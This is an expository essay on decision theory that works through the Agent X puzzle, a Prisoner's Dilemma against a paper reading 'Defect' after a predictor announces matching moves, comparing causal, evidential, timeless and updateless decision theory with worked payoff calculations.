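# Cooperating with a Known Defector When a Predictor Says You Will Make the Same Move

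## The puzzle and the theories that answer it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. One of its puzzles concerns a single move in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Your opponent is called Agent X. Before you move, Omega, a predictor that reliably foresees choices and does not lie, tells you that you and Agent X will make the same move. But Agent X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Do you cooperate or defect?

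One reason to defect is that the word on the paper will not change, so cooperating seems to give something away for nothing. But Omega has told you that the moves will match, and if they match, you would rather both were "cooperate". Omega's statement and the word on the paper together already imply that you will defect, because X defects and you match X. It is therefore unclear what you are doing when you consider cooperating, and much of the disagreement comes from this.

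### The payoffs and the case for defecting

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name, along with the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Write C for cooperate and D for defect, and put your own move first, so that (D, C) means that you defect against a cooperator. The standard payoffs to you are these:

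| | X plays C | X plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **You play C** | 2 | 0 |
| **You play D** | 3 | 1 |

If X cooperates, you get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If X defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. You do better by defecting in either case, so game theorists say that defecting (D) strictly dominates cooperating (C). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that to use this argument you need to know your own payoffs but nothing about the other player's mind. If both players follow it, they finish at (D, D) with 1 each, although (C, C) would have given them 2 each.

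Against the paper, only the right-hand column of the table matters, because X's move is D. In that column, defecting gives you 1 and cooperating gives you 0. Omega's announcement that you and X will make the same move rules out (C, D) and (D, C). That leaves the diagonal, where cooperating gives you 2 and defecting gives you 1. Only (D, D) is in both the column and the diagonal.

### Newcomb's problem

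Philosophers were arguing about dominance and reliable predictors long before the piece-of-paper case. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in B if it expected you to take B alone, and left B empty if it expected you to take both. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

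The case for two-boxing is again dominance, because taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever B holds. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) illustrates this with a friend who can see into B from behind. She sees either a million dollars or an empty box, and what she sees does not change while you decide. The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way people choose, those who take B alone average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while those who take both average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

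Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are the same puzzle. In his version of the dilemma, you and I are prisoners who are each offered $1,000 and may also get a million. I get the million if and only if you leave your thousand alone, and nothing I do now affects whether I get it. Newcomb's problem differs only in that I get the million if and only if someone predicts that I will leave my thousand alone.

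Lewis closes that gap by removing inessential features of Newcomb's problem. The prediction need not come before the choice, provided the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as some process takes place whose outcome could warrant one. The best such process is simulation, in which someone builds a replica of the chooser, puts it in a replica of the chooser's predicament, and sees what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most readily available replica is the other prisoner, who is in the same predicament. So the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, with each prisoner in the predictor's role for the other.

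The standard payoffs fit this description exactly. Defecting adds 1 to your score whatever X does, and X's cooperation adds 2 whatever you do. Lewis's threshold for when the two lines of argument support different choices therefore applies directly. Let r be the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Let p be the average of your confidence that the prediction is right given that you take the small prize and your confidence that it is right given that you leave it. If expected value is calculated by treating your choice as evidence, leaving the small prize has the higher expected value when p exceeds (1 + r)/2. With Newcomb's sums, r is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. With the standard payoffs, r is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.75.

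None of this favours cooperation. Lewis took both boxes, and he thought it rational to defect however alike the prisoners were, because neither prisoner's choice affects whether the other defects. Not everyone accepts that the two puzzles are the same, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites arguments by Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez that they differ significantly.

In his paper, Lewis lists marks on paper among the things that might serve as a replica of a person, so long as they reproduce the person by way of some complicated isomorphism. Agent X also consists of marks on paper, but they form a single word and don't reproduce anyone's reasoning. You expect its move to match yours only because Omega told you to.

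### Four theories of choice

Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, you choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, you take both boxes. Isaacs and Levinstein give the reasoning in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*: the money is either in the opaque box or not, it is too late to change that, and either way you cause a better result by taking both. Suppose you play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of yourself in another room, and let q be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2q to you, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever q is, so you defect, the copy does the same, and you each get 1. Causal theorists know that their agents leave Newcomb's game poorer. They usually reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people,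 and that this is not a reason to be irrational.

Under **evidential decision theory (EDT)**, you choose the act with the best expected outcome, using probabilities conditional on your performing that act. This is often described as choosing the act you would be gladdest to hear you had performed. Given that you one-box, B is almost certainly full, so you one-box. Given that you cooperate with an exact copy, the copy cooperates and you get 2, while if you defect you get 1, so you cooperate. The match need not be perfect. If you each think there is an 80% chance that the other's move will match your own, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

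The standard objection to EDT is the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. You enjoy smoking, but doing it would be evidence that you have the lesion. On the simple form of EDT you therefore abstain, which gives up the pleasure without reducing your risk of cancer. (Some evidential theorists have refinements that let them smoke, though Yudkowsky and Soares note that those refinements also make them two-box.) Under CDT you smoke. So it can look as though you must either two-box and smoke or one-box and abstain, even though you would do best over both problems by one-boxing and smoking.

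Eliezer Yudkowsky designed **timeless decision theory (TDT)** to give both of those answers. Under TDT, you choose as if you were setting the output of the computation you implement, wherever that computation is run. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) illustrates the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. You could inspect every part of both machines and still not know what they would display. Yet if you learned that the one on Mars showed 56,088, you would conclude that the one on Venus did too, even before light could have travelled between them. After the inspection, you are still uncertain about the product, and both displays depend on it. Yudkowsky proposes putting unknown answers like this into the causal diagram as if they were causes, and treating your own decision as one of them.

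If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating you, you and the simulation are like the two calculators. Supposing that you one-box means supposing that the simulation did too, in which case B is full, so you one-box. You also cooperate with an exact copy, since its reasoning has the same output as yours. But a lesion does not run your reasoning or anything that tracks it, so you smoke, because supposing that you smoke does not change whether you have the lesion.

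Yudkowsky criticizes CDT on this point. A causal theorist who has watched a thousand of the predictor's games will infer the contents of B from another player's choice. When his own turn comes, he imagines his choice varying while the simulation's stays fixed, which amounts to imagining one computation giving two different answers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later reworked the theory as functional decision theory (FDT), under which you choose by considering what would follow if your decision function had a different output. Under theories of this family, whether an agent cooperates depends on its opponent. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) observes that an FDT agent cooperates with its twin but stops cooperating when it meets a CDT agent, which does not share its decision function.

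Wei Dai set out **updateless decision theory (UDT)** in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In UDT, you treat yourself as a program that takes all your memories and observations as input and returns an output. For each possible output, you consider what would follow if every process running your program, or a logically equivalent one, returned that output on that input. You then return the output with the best overall consequences, weighing the possible worlds as you would have before receiving the input. In the general form of the theory, you choose a policy, a rule that gives a move for each thing you might observe, and you judge it before taking any observation into account.

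Under UDT, you one-box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's calculation depends on what your program returns. You cooperate with an exact copy because it receives the same input and returns the same output. UDT's distinctive feature appears when you have already learned something unwelcome, as in a case Dai uses called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. Given what you now know, paying loses you $100. Judged from before the toss, however, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, so under UDT you pay, even though the policy benefits you only on tails and you know the coin landed heads.

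### How the piece of paper came into it

Newcomb's problem and the exact copy separate CDT from the other three theories, but they don't separate those three from one another. The piece of paper came up in an argument about TDT. On 4 February 2010, Gary Drescher posted *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* on the forum LessWrong. He objected that TDT's notion of one computation depending on another was so loose that your choice could count as controlling a digit of pi. Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a tentative repair, which he admitted looked rather ad hoc. He introduced Agent X to show that the repair solved at least one problem besides Drescher's.

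Yudkowsky imagines Omega telling him that he makes the same decision in the Prisoner's Dilemma as Agent X, and he denies that this means he must cooperate. Two agents can make the same move for unrelated reasons, and Omega could have found the match just by simulating both. The piece of paper is the extreme case because it would do nothing differently if he cooperated.

His wording leaves open whether the player knows what Agent X is, and a commenter on *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* asked about this. If you don't know, you have to weigh the chance that X is a DefectBot, which defects whatever you do, against the chance that it is a CooperateBot, which always cooperates, or a copy of you. If you know that X is a DefectBot, you no longer have to weigh these chances, and the puzzle is at its hardest.

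The example came up again when a reader going back over old discussions asked whether Yudkowsky still believed his remark. The exchange that followed produced four answers. One commenter would defect, since X is a piece of paper and Omega's claim, though true, gives no reason to cooperate with it. Another would cooperate, because the announcement leaves only (C, C) and (D, D) to choose between, regardless of why the moves match. The third answer was a warning that cooperating with a DefectBot is "playing chicken with Omega", because it would make Omega's statement false and so might make your own situation one that never occurs. The fourth, a reply to this warning, was that cooperating has no real downside, because it wins if X's move does match yours, and otherwise the only loser is a version of you that does not exist.

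## Why timeless decision theory defects against the piece of paper

Yudkowsky's answer was to defect. This seems odd because a TDT agent cooperates with an exact copy on the grounds that their moves are bound to match, and Omega has also guaranteed that your move matches Agent X's. The two cases differ in whether the other player's move depends on your decision, but in early 2010 TDT had no settled definition of "depends".

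### Changing a decision in the diagram

Under TDT, you work out the consequences of each option with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The technique comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Yudkowsky explained his use of it in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). To see what would follow if a variable had a different value, you replace the equation that normally determines its value with the new value, which Yudkowsky calls surgery. You then recompute everything downstream and change nothing upstream.

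A causal decision theorist performs surgery on the physical act. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of box B are not downstream of your hand reaching for a box, so they stay as they were and taking both boxes looks better. A TDT agent performs surgery on the output of the computation that makes the decision. Your reaching and the predictor's earlier filling of the box are both downstream of that output, so both change with it. In symbols, you pick the action A with the largest value of

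Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe),

summed over the possible outcomes O. U(O) is how much you value O, and the arrow □→ means that O would follow if surgery set the output to A.

An example of Drescher's shows why ordinary inference can't replace surgery. Suppose you have seven actions, numbered 1 to 7, and each is worth its own number. You work out that action 7 is worth 7. Then you consider action 6 and reason that, since you always take the best action, your taking action 6 would mean it was worth at least 7, when it is worth only 6. Surgery blocks this inference by cutting the link between your output and the reasons that would have produced it.

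You also recompute things you have already seen if they depend on your decision. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, you are dying of thirst in a desert, and a driver who can read you well will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $100 on arrival. Once you are in the city, paying gets you nothing further. A TDT agent still pays, because she reasons that if she had decided not to, the driver would have left her in the desert, even though she can see that he didn't.

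Yudkowsky gives a computation's output its own node in the diagram because of a rule about causal graphs. If you know every common cause of two things and have observed none of their common effects, your remaining uncertainty about one should be independent of your uncertainty about the other. The calculators on Mars and Venus, which both compute 123 × 456, break this rule unless you add the product as a common cause that you haven't observed. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* adds that the product behaves like a cause in another way. If two calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, you would conclude that the third had probably made an error.

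Your decision is supposed to affect not only other runs of the same computation but also any computation "dependent" on it. In the same post, Yudkowsky admitted gaps in the theory, including how to draw that dependence. Drescher asked him what "dependent" meant, and *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* opens by quoting his answer. By his definition, a second computation depends on yours if you can, at least in some cases, learn something new about its output by supposing various outputs for yours, given that you don't already know all the mathematical facts. In the "nice form" of dependence, you can infer the second computation's exact output from each possible output of yours.

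### Drescher's digit of pi

Drescher's counterexample starts from a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which he had set out in his book *Good and Real*. You can see whether the large box holds $1,000,000 before you choose. The predictor simulates what you would do if you saw the million, and it puts the million there if and only if the simulated you takes the large box alone. A contrary player, who would take both boxes if he saw the million but only the large box if he saw it empty, therefore finds the large box empty and takes it alone. This is consistent with the rules because the predictor only simulates what he would do if he saw the million.

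Both CDT and EDT recommend two-boxing here. EDT does so because once you have seen the money, your choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. When the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz taught the problem, he noticed that many of his one-boxing students thought their reasoning also applied to the transparent version, which means they weren't evidential theorists. In his criticism of functional decision theory, Schwarz calls two-boxing the rational choice because it guarantees you $1,000 more. Under TDT, you take one box because, as in the desert, you reason that the million wouldn't be there if you were going to two-box.

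Drescher then adds a digit of pi. The predictor has two modules. One is an infallible simulator whose output, Sim, is true if you would one-box on seeing the million. The other computes the ith digit of pi, for an enormous random i, and its output, Zero, is true if that digit is 0. (Drescher called these D and E.) You know i but can't do the calculation, so you give Zero a probability of 0.1. The predictor puts the million in the box if exactly one of Sim and Zero is true (Sim xor Zero).

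If you look and see the million, exactly one of Sim and Zero is true. Sim is true if you one-box and false if you two-box, so Zero is false if you one-box and true if you two-box. Each output of your decision lets you infer the exact output of the digit module, which is the nice form of dependence. So when you consider two-boxing, you must set the digit to 0 along with your decision, and if you want it to be 0 badly enough, you will two-box for that reason. Taken literally, the definition goes wrong even if you don't care about pi, because changing Sim and Zero together leaves the box full in either case, so two-boxing seems to gain you $1,000.

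You can't affect the digits of pi. A reply in the thread suggests imagining a large number of players, each with a different i. About 100 of every 1,000 have a zero digit, whether they would one-box or two-box on seeing the million. However, about 900 of every 1,000 one-boxers find the million, compared with about 100 of every 1,000 two-boxers.

Another commenter was not convinced. He argued that all the two-boxers who saw the million had a zero digit, and he had already seen the million, so by two-boxing he would just be choosing to be one of them. The reply was that this fails if the box would probably have been empty had you been a two-boxer. I think this is right, but it assumes that the digit would have been the same and the contents of the box different. You can't derive that from the fact that exactly one of Sim and Zero is true, because that fact is symmetric between them.

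### The same problem as a program

Wei Dai posted a solution using UDT, in the form of a short program describing the world. It calls the agent's decision procedure, S, in two places: once when the predictor asks what S returns on seeing the million, and again when the player actually chooses. It pays out according to the boxes taken, plus a bonus of $1 billion if the digit is 0, to represent a strong wish for a zero. Whatever the player's policy on seeing the million, the player should take both boxes on finding the large one empty, because that gets $1,000 instead of nothing. The payouts without the bonus are these:

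| Policy on seeing the million | Digit is 0 (probability 0.1) | Digit is not 0 (probability 0.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Box empty: $1,000 | Box full: $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| Two-box | Box full: $1,001,000 | Box empty: $1,000 | $101,000 |

The averages follow from the program. One-boxing gives 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,100. Two-boxing gives 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. The bonus adds 0.1 × $1 billion, or $100 million, to both averages, so it doesn't favour either policy. One-boxing is ahead by $799,100 however much you want the digit to be 0.

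The updateless step is that S evaluates its policies without using the observation that the box is full, so the digit is independent of what S returns. If S used the observation, it would know that exactly one of Sim and Zero was true, and the digit would again seem to depend on its choice.

A commenter objected that Dai had built the answer into his program. The predictor's simulation and the player's choice both call S, so changing S changes both. The simulation could instead call a fixed procedure, S1, that happens to return the same thing as S, and it would then stay the same when S changed. If S1 one-boxes on seeing the million, the player averages $901,000 by two-boxing and $900,100 by one-boxing. If S1 two-boxes, the averages are $101,000 and $100,900. Two-boxing pays more in both cases, which is the causal theorist's conclusion. The commenter agreed that Dai's program was the correct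 one, but wanted a principle for choosing it over the alternative.

Dai replied that in these problems Omega has supposedly given us enough evidence to trust its description of how the world works. An agent would identify the world programs that call it with the inputs it has received. This reply seems adequate where the predictor runs a copy of your code. It is less helpful where the predictor uses some other procedure that gives the same answers, because UDT then needs an account of dependence as much as TDT does. For Agent X, at least, the program is easy to write, because the opponent's move is a constant and nothing in the program computes it by calling S.

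### Yudkowsky's repair

Yudkowsky saw two ways to keep the digit fixed. One was to build a complete diagram of which mathematical facts make which others true, so you could trace what a different decision would and wouldn't change. The other was to treat mathematical knowledge differently depending on whether you got it by reasoning or by looking at the world. In Drescher's problem, you learn by looking in a box that exactly one of Sim and Zero is true.

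Each has difficulties. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so if you suppose that a false mathematical statement is true, every other statement follows, and you couldn't use the diagram to work out what would have been different. One reply to the distinction between reasoning and looking is the example of an automatic theorem prover that reports that a conjecture is true. You read the report off a screen, but you have surely learned a mathematical fact by mathematics. A predictor could also calculate from the laws of physics that the box would be full and tell you so without your opening your eyes.

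Yudkowsky preferred the second approach and proposed a rule for applying it. Once your decision computation has finished somewhere and affected something physical, you draw a causal boundary around it and treat everything it then affects as an ordinary causal effect. Under this rule, you can't treat a downstream observation as a purely logical fact and infer other mathematical facts from it.

In the pi problem, this gives a diagram with an arrow from your decision to the simulator's output, and arrows from both that output and the digit to the box. When you set your decision to two-boxing, the simulator's output changes and you recalculate the contents of the box, but the digit keeps its probability of 0.1. You conclude that the box would probably be empty if you two-boxed, so you one-box.

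The Agent X case has the same structure. Omega runs a simulation of you, looks at X, and compares the two moves. Arrows run from your decision and from X to the result of the comparison, which Omega announces. If you set your decision to cooperating, the simulation of you cooperates too, and the comparison finds a mismatch. The paper still has "Defect" written on it, so you get 0. If you set your decision to defecting, you get 1, so you defect.

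Suppose two coins are lying on a table, and a friend who can see both tells you that they match. If you then learn that the first is heads, you can infer that the second is too. But if you turn the first one over, the second stays as it is, and the friend's remark is no longer true. The remark is a common effect of the two coins. Learning about a common effect links your beliefs about its causes, which is why the rule about the calculators applies only if you have observed no common effects. But this link does not let you change one cause by changing the other.

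Under the definition that Yudkowsky had given Drescher, an agent who didn't know what X was would have cooperated. From the announcement, you can infer that X cooperates if you suppose that you cooperate, and that X defects if you suppose that you defect. X therefore depends on you in the nice form, and cooperating seems to get you 2 instead of 1. Yudkowsky remarks that without his principle, your decision would be correlated with all sorts of things, such as the price of fish and whether it is raining. Anyone could arrange this by predicting your next move, looking out of the window, and truthfully telling you whether "you cooperate" and "it is raining" have the same truth value.

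#### Comparing the code instead of the moves

The repair still has to allow cooperation with a copy, so Yudkowsky looks at how you learned that your moves match. If you examine your own code and X's code, you might see that they must return the same output without yet knowing what it is. Nobody has run your decision to establish the match, so there is no finished computation to draw a boundary around. X's output therefore changes with yours in the diagram, and you cooperate. Yudkowsky suggests that your decision controls X only if the correlation between them arises without anyone having already computed your decision.

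A match with the paper can't arise in this way. X's "code" always returns "Defect", so proving that your code returns the same output means proving that you defect. You would then know your output, but you could treat the match as a kind of control only if you didn't know it. Without that proof, you learn nothing about your own move from reading the word on the paper. Only something that has observed or predicted your move can report that the two agree.

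The principle must allow for simulations that preserve dependence, because in Newcomb's problem the predictor also computes your decision in advance, and a TDT agent one-boxes because of it. There, you know how the predictor works, so even before anyone tells you the result, you know that its simulation runs your computation. The announcement alone gives you no reason to cooperate with Agent X, but you would have one without it if you knew that Agent X was a copy of you.

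#### Does the rule define anything?

Drescher complained that the rule was circular. To apply it, you first have to identify the physical facts that depend on your decision, which requires knowing what "depend" means here. The original definition covers only one computation's dependence on another, not a box's dependence on a computation. You can't use the arrows in the diagram to define it either, because you need the definition to decide where the arrows go. Drescher pointed out that the theory gave wildly different answers according to how one settled this.

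Yudkowsky answered by separating inference from causation. An earthquake sets off a burglar alarm, not the reverse, although you can infer either from the other. Logical implication has no such direction, since "if not A, then B" is equivalent to both "if not B, then A" and "A or B". He therefore wanted to represent your mathematical uncertainty as a graph of two-way inferences, and your uncertainty about the physical world as a graph of one-way causal arrows that depends on the first. To evaluate a decision, you change it in the mathematical graph, draw the logical inferences that follow, and then compute the effects in the physical graph. If you have already observed something that physically depends on the decision, you recompute it in the physical graph and never use the observation to draw inferences in the mathematical one.

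He conceded that this needed an explicit rule. When you evaluate your options, the store of logical facts must exclude any mathematical knowledge you gained by observing an effect of your output or of its logical consequences. He said he could hope that this rule was a special case of something more elegant, "but it would only be hope". Drescher asked him to set out the revised theory in one place and to define precisely any sense of "dependency" it used.

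I don't think the reply fully answers the complaint. It explains why arrows have a direction in the physical part of the diagram, but you still have to decide which computations are logically tied to yours, and Yudkowsky's only way to do that is the original test of what you can infer. Simpler versions of the rule also have problems. Someone in the thread suggested banning any inference from one logical fact to another that goes through a physical fact. But Omega could set up a game in which your best move depends on the result of a long calculation, and show you a physical clue that reveals both the result and its prediction of your move. The ban would stop you from using the clue, even though you would need it to play well.

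The piece of paper is an easier case. You don't need a general theory of mathematical dependence to see that the word on it doesn't depend on your decision, because someone wrote it without using any procedure resembling yours. Any account on which X's move did vary with yours would have to infer that dependence from the announcement alone, and by the same reasoning a similar announcement about the weather would give you control of the weather.

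### If only matching moves are possible

One of the commenters who would cooperate rejected this whole line of thought, arguing that once you know the moves are correlated, the reasons for the correlation are irrelevant. On this view, Omega's statement makes (C, D) and (D, C) so unlikely that you can ignore them. That leaves (C, C), which gives you 2, and (D, D), which gives you 1, so you should cooperate. If Omega had said instead that the moves would be different, you would be choosing between (D, C) and (C, D), and you should defect.

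The argument works against a copy, where your decision settles which of the two matching pairs occurs. It is also appealing when you know nothing about X. But it depends on your being able to choose which pair occurs, and the announcement establishes only that one of them will. As another commenter noted, if Omega told you that your answer would match the Nth digit of pi, you still couldn't choose that digit.

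The commenter's second example creates a difficulty for the argument when X is the piece of paper. Suppose Omega announces that you and X will make different moves. By the argument, you should defect to get the 3 for (D, C) instead of the 0 for (C, D). But X defects whatever you do, so you could get the 3 only if the paper changed. The only pair consistent with both the paper and the announcement is (C, D), the worst outcome in the table for you.

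A related case shows how ignoring the source of a correlation can lose an agent money. In the *termite dilemma*, also known as XOR Blackmail, an honest predictor who wants money sends a letter to the owner of an apartment building. The letter says that either the owner will pay the predictor $1,000 or the building already has a terrible termite infestation, but not both. The predictor did not cause any infestation, and dealing with one would cost $1,000,000. Given the letter, the owner either pays and has no termites or refuses and has them. An evidential decision theorist pays, because losing $1,000 is better news than losing $1,000,000. But paying doesn't remove termites. An owner who would pay gets the letter when the building is clean, and an owner who would refuse gets it when the building is infested, so being willing to pay loses money without changing how many buildings have termites.

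#### What EDT recommends when X is unknown

The "matching moves" argument is close to the calculation you would do under EDT, which uses probabilities conditional on your own act. Suppose Omega never errs and you don't know what X is. Given the announcement and that you cooperate, X cooperates with probability 1 and you get 2. Given that you defect, X defects with probability 1 and you get only 1, so under EDT you cooperate.

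Under EDT you cooperate whatever kinds of opponent you think are likely, as long as you leave some chance of each move. If you think X is a DefectBot with probability 0.9 and a CooperateBot with probability 0.1, you are certain that nothing you do affects it. You still cooperate under EDT, for an expected payoff of 2 rather than 1. One commenter at first thought that equally likely DefectBots and CooperateBots would cancel out, but then accepted a correction that they make cooperating better. The correction is right under EDT, because your cooperating would prove that X was a CooperateBot.

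Under TDT with the boundary rule, your choice depends on c, your probability, when you choose, that X runs the same computation as you. If it does, cooperating gets you 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. If X is a DefectBot or a CooperateBot, its move is fixed and cooperating loses you 1. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1, so you cooperate only if c is more than one half. When X is certain to be one of these two bots, c is 0 and you defect.

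#### What happens when you read the paper

Once you know that X defects, the evidential calculation loses its footing. To find the value of cooperating, you need the probability of each outcome given that you cooperate. A conditional probability is a ratio. The probability of "X cooperates" given "you cooperate" is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that you cooperate. But if you are certain that X defects and certain that the moves match, the probability that you cooperate is 0, and the ratio is 0 divided by 0. It has no value, so EDT in this form assigns no expected value to cooperating. You can't conclude that cooperating is worth 2, as the "matching moves" argument has it, or that it is worth 0, as the column for a defecting opponent suggests. (Whether you can sensibly deliberate about an act to which you give no probability is a further problem.)

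You can see why no value is forthcoming by putting a little doubt back. Suppose that Omega always tells you whether the moves match and is wrong with probability e, whatever the moves are. (An Omega that sometimes stays silent would call for a different calculation.) Suppose also that there is a probability m that you have misread the paper and that it really has "Cooperate" written on it. If you cooperate and Omega announces a match, there are two explanations. Either you misread the paper and Omega is right, which has a weight of m(1 − e), or you read it correctly and Omega is wrong, which has a weight of (1 − m)e. The expected value of cooperating is therefore

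2m(1 − e) / [m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e].

If m is 1% and e is 0.1%, cooperating is worth about 1.82. Defecting is worth very slightly more than 1, so under EDT you cooperate. If m is 0.1% and e is 1%, cooperating is worth about 0.18 and you defect. When m and e are equal, cooperating is worth exactly 1 and defecting is still barely ahead. The choice depends on the ratio of m to e, however small both are. If both are 0, the ratio is undefined and EDT gives no answer.

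Under TDT, neither the chance that you misread the paper nor the chance that Omega made a mistake affects the choice, because the word on the paper is the same whichever move you make. If it is "Defect", defecting gets you 1 instead of 0. If it is "Cooperate", defecting gets you 3 instead of 2.

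## When cooperating pays: how the predictor decides to speak

One commenter in the thread argued for cooperating without claiming that you have any control over X. He thought cooperating wins if X's move is correlated with yours and does no harm otherwise, because you would then lose only in a situation that never arises. Other commenters denied that you can ignore such situations, but we will assume for now that you can.

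The argument is still incomplete because Yudkowsky didn't specify what would have happened if Omega had not made the announcement. Omega might have kept quiet and let you play anyway, or it might have called off the game. You can't tell whether cooperating leaves you worse off until you know which. The two models below fill this gap with simple assumptions. They are only illustrations, and nobody in the thread proposed them.

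Omega can't avoid the problem by always saying one or the other of "same" and "different". Suppose X defects, and you would cooperate on hearing "same" and defect on hearing "different". Your move would then differ from X's if Omega said "same" and match it if Omega said "different". Both announcements would be false, so an honest Omega couldn't make either.

### When you know that X defects

In Model 1, you know that X is the piece of paper. Omega predicts how you would reply to the announcement and is wrong with probability e, whichever reply you would give. It makes the announcement only if it expects you to defect, because it expects the moves to match only in that case. Otherwise you enter the alternative branch, which is worth v to you on average.

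Suppose you would cooperate on hearing the announcement. With probability 1 − e, Omega foresees this and you get v. With probability e, it wrongly expects you to defect, so it makes the announcement, you cooperate with a defector, and you get 0. If you would defect, Omega foresees it with probability 1 − e and you get 1, and with probability e it wrongly keeps quiet and you get v. The expected payoffs are

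cooperating: (1 − e)v + e × 0

defecting: (1 − e) × 1 + e × v.

Cooperating is better if (1 − e)v is more than (1 − e) + ev, or equivalently if v(1 − 2e) is more than 1 − e. As long as e is below one half, you can divide by 1 − 2e without reversing the inequality, and the condition becomes

v > (1 − e)/(1 − 2e).

| Value of the alternative branch | Cooperate, e = 0 | Defect, e = 0 | Cooperate, e = 0.01 | Defect, e = 0.01 |
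|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| v = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| v = 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.01 |

If Omega calls off the game and you get nothing, v is 0 and cooperating is a mistake even with a perfect predictor. You never receive the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector, but you forgo the 1 you would have received by defecting.

If Omega keeps quiet and you play against the same piece of paper, you can defect after the silence and get 1, so v is 1. This is probably the most natural way to complete the story, and it suits the commenter best. With a perfect predictor, you get 1 whether you would cooperate or defect on hearing the announcement, so you lose nothing by cooperating. With a 1% error rate, cooperating lowers your average payoff by 0.01, because 1% of the time you hear the announcement anyway and get 0. In general, when v = 1, you lose an average of e by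 cooperating, where e is the error rate. Cooperating is never better here, so even a very small chance of error favours defecting.

For v to be 2, the alternative branch has to contain something better than a game against a DefectBot. For instance, Omega might replace the paper with a copy of you, and you and the copy would cooperate. You should then be the kind of player who cooperates on hearing the announcement, since that is how you get to play the copy. But you don't gain anything from the paper, which still has "Defect" written on it. The less accurate the predictor is, the higher v has to be to justify cooperating. It has to be more than 1.125 if e is 0.1, and more than 2 if e is one third.

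The theories disagree when v is 2. Once you have heard the announcement and know that X defects, cooperating causes you to get 0 and defecting 1, so you defect under CDT. With e above 0, these are also your expected payoffs given each move, so you defect under EDT too. Under UDT, you compare the two replies as you would have before hearing anything, and cooperate for an average of 1.98. A TDT agent can reach the same answer by the reasoning she uses in Parfit's Hitchhiker, where she pays the driver although she is already in the city. She treats the announcement as an effect of her decision and recomputes it. The payoff of 0 for cooperating with the paper in Yudkowsky's diagram depends on the assumption that the game goes ahead on the same terms after Omega finds a mismatch.

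*Problematic Problems for TDT* notes that agents that follow TDT or UDT may one-box in Newcomb's problem even when the boxes are transparent and the predictor occasionally makes mistakes. Suppose Drescher's predictor, without the digit of pi, is wrong with probability e = 0.01, and you take both boxes if you find the large one empty. One-boxing when you see the million then averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while two-boxing averages 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

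One-boxing is better whenever the ratio of the large prize to the small one exceeds (1 − e)/(1 − 2e), the same threshold as in Model 1. With a ratio of 1,000, one-boxing is better until e reaches about 49.97%. Agent X leaves much less room for prediction error. If the alternative branch is another game against the paper, the corresponding ratio is 1, which doesn't exceed the threshold at any error rate.

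### When you don't know what X is

The commenter who defended cooperating may have been thinking of an unknown opponent. Another participant thought the chance that X was a copy of you was a reason to cooperate. He came to agree that cooperating is also favoured when X is equally likely to be a DefectBot or a CooperateBot, which follows from conditioning on the announcement.

Model 2 tests that reasoning. X is a CooperateBot or a DefectBot with equal probability, and you can't tell which. Omega is a perfect predictor. It makes the announcement if your reply would match X's move, and otherwise it keeps quiet and you play X anyway. You need a policy covering both situations, which gives four possibilities:

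| If you hear the announcement | If Omega is silent | X is a CooperateBot | X is a DefectBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Defect | Silence: 3 | Announcement: 1 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | Silence: 2 | Announcement: 1 | 1.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Announcement: 2 | Silence: 1 | 1.5 |
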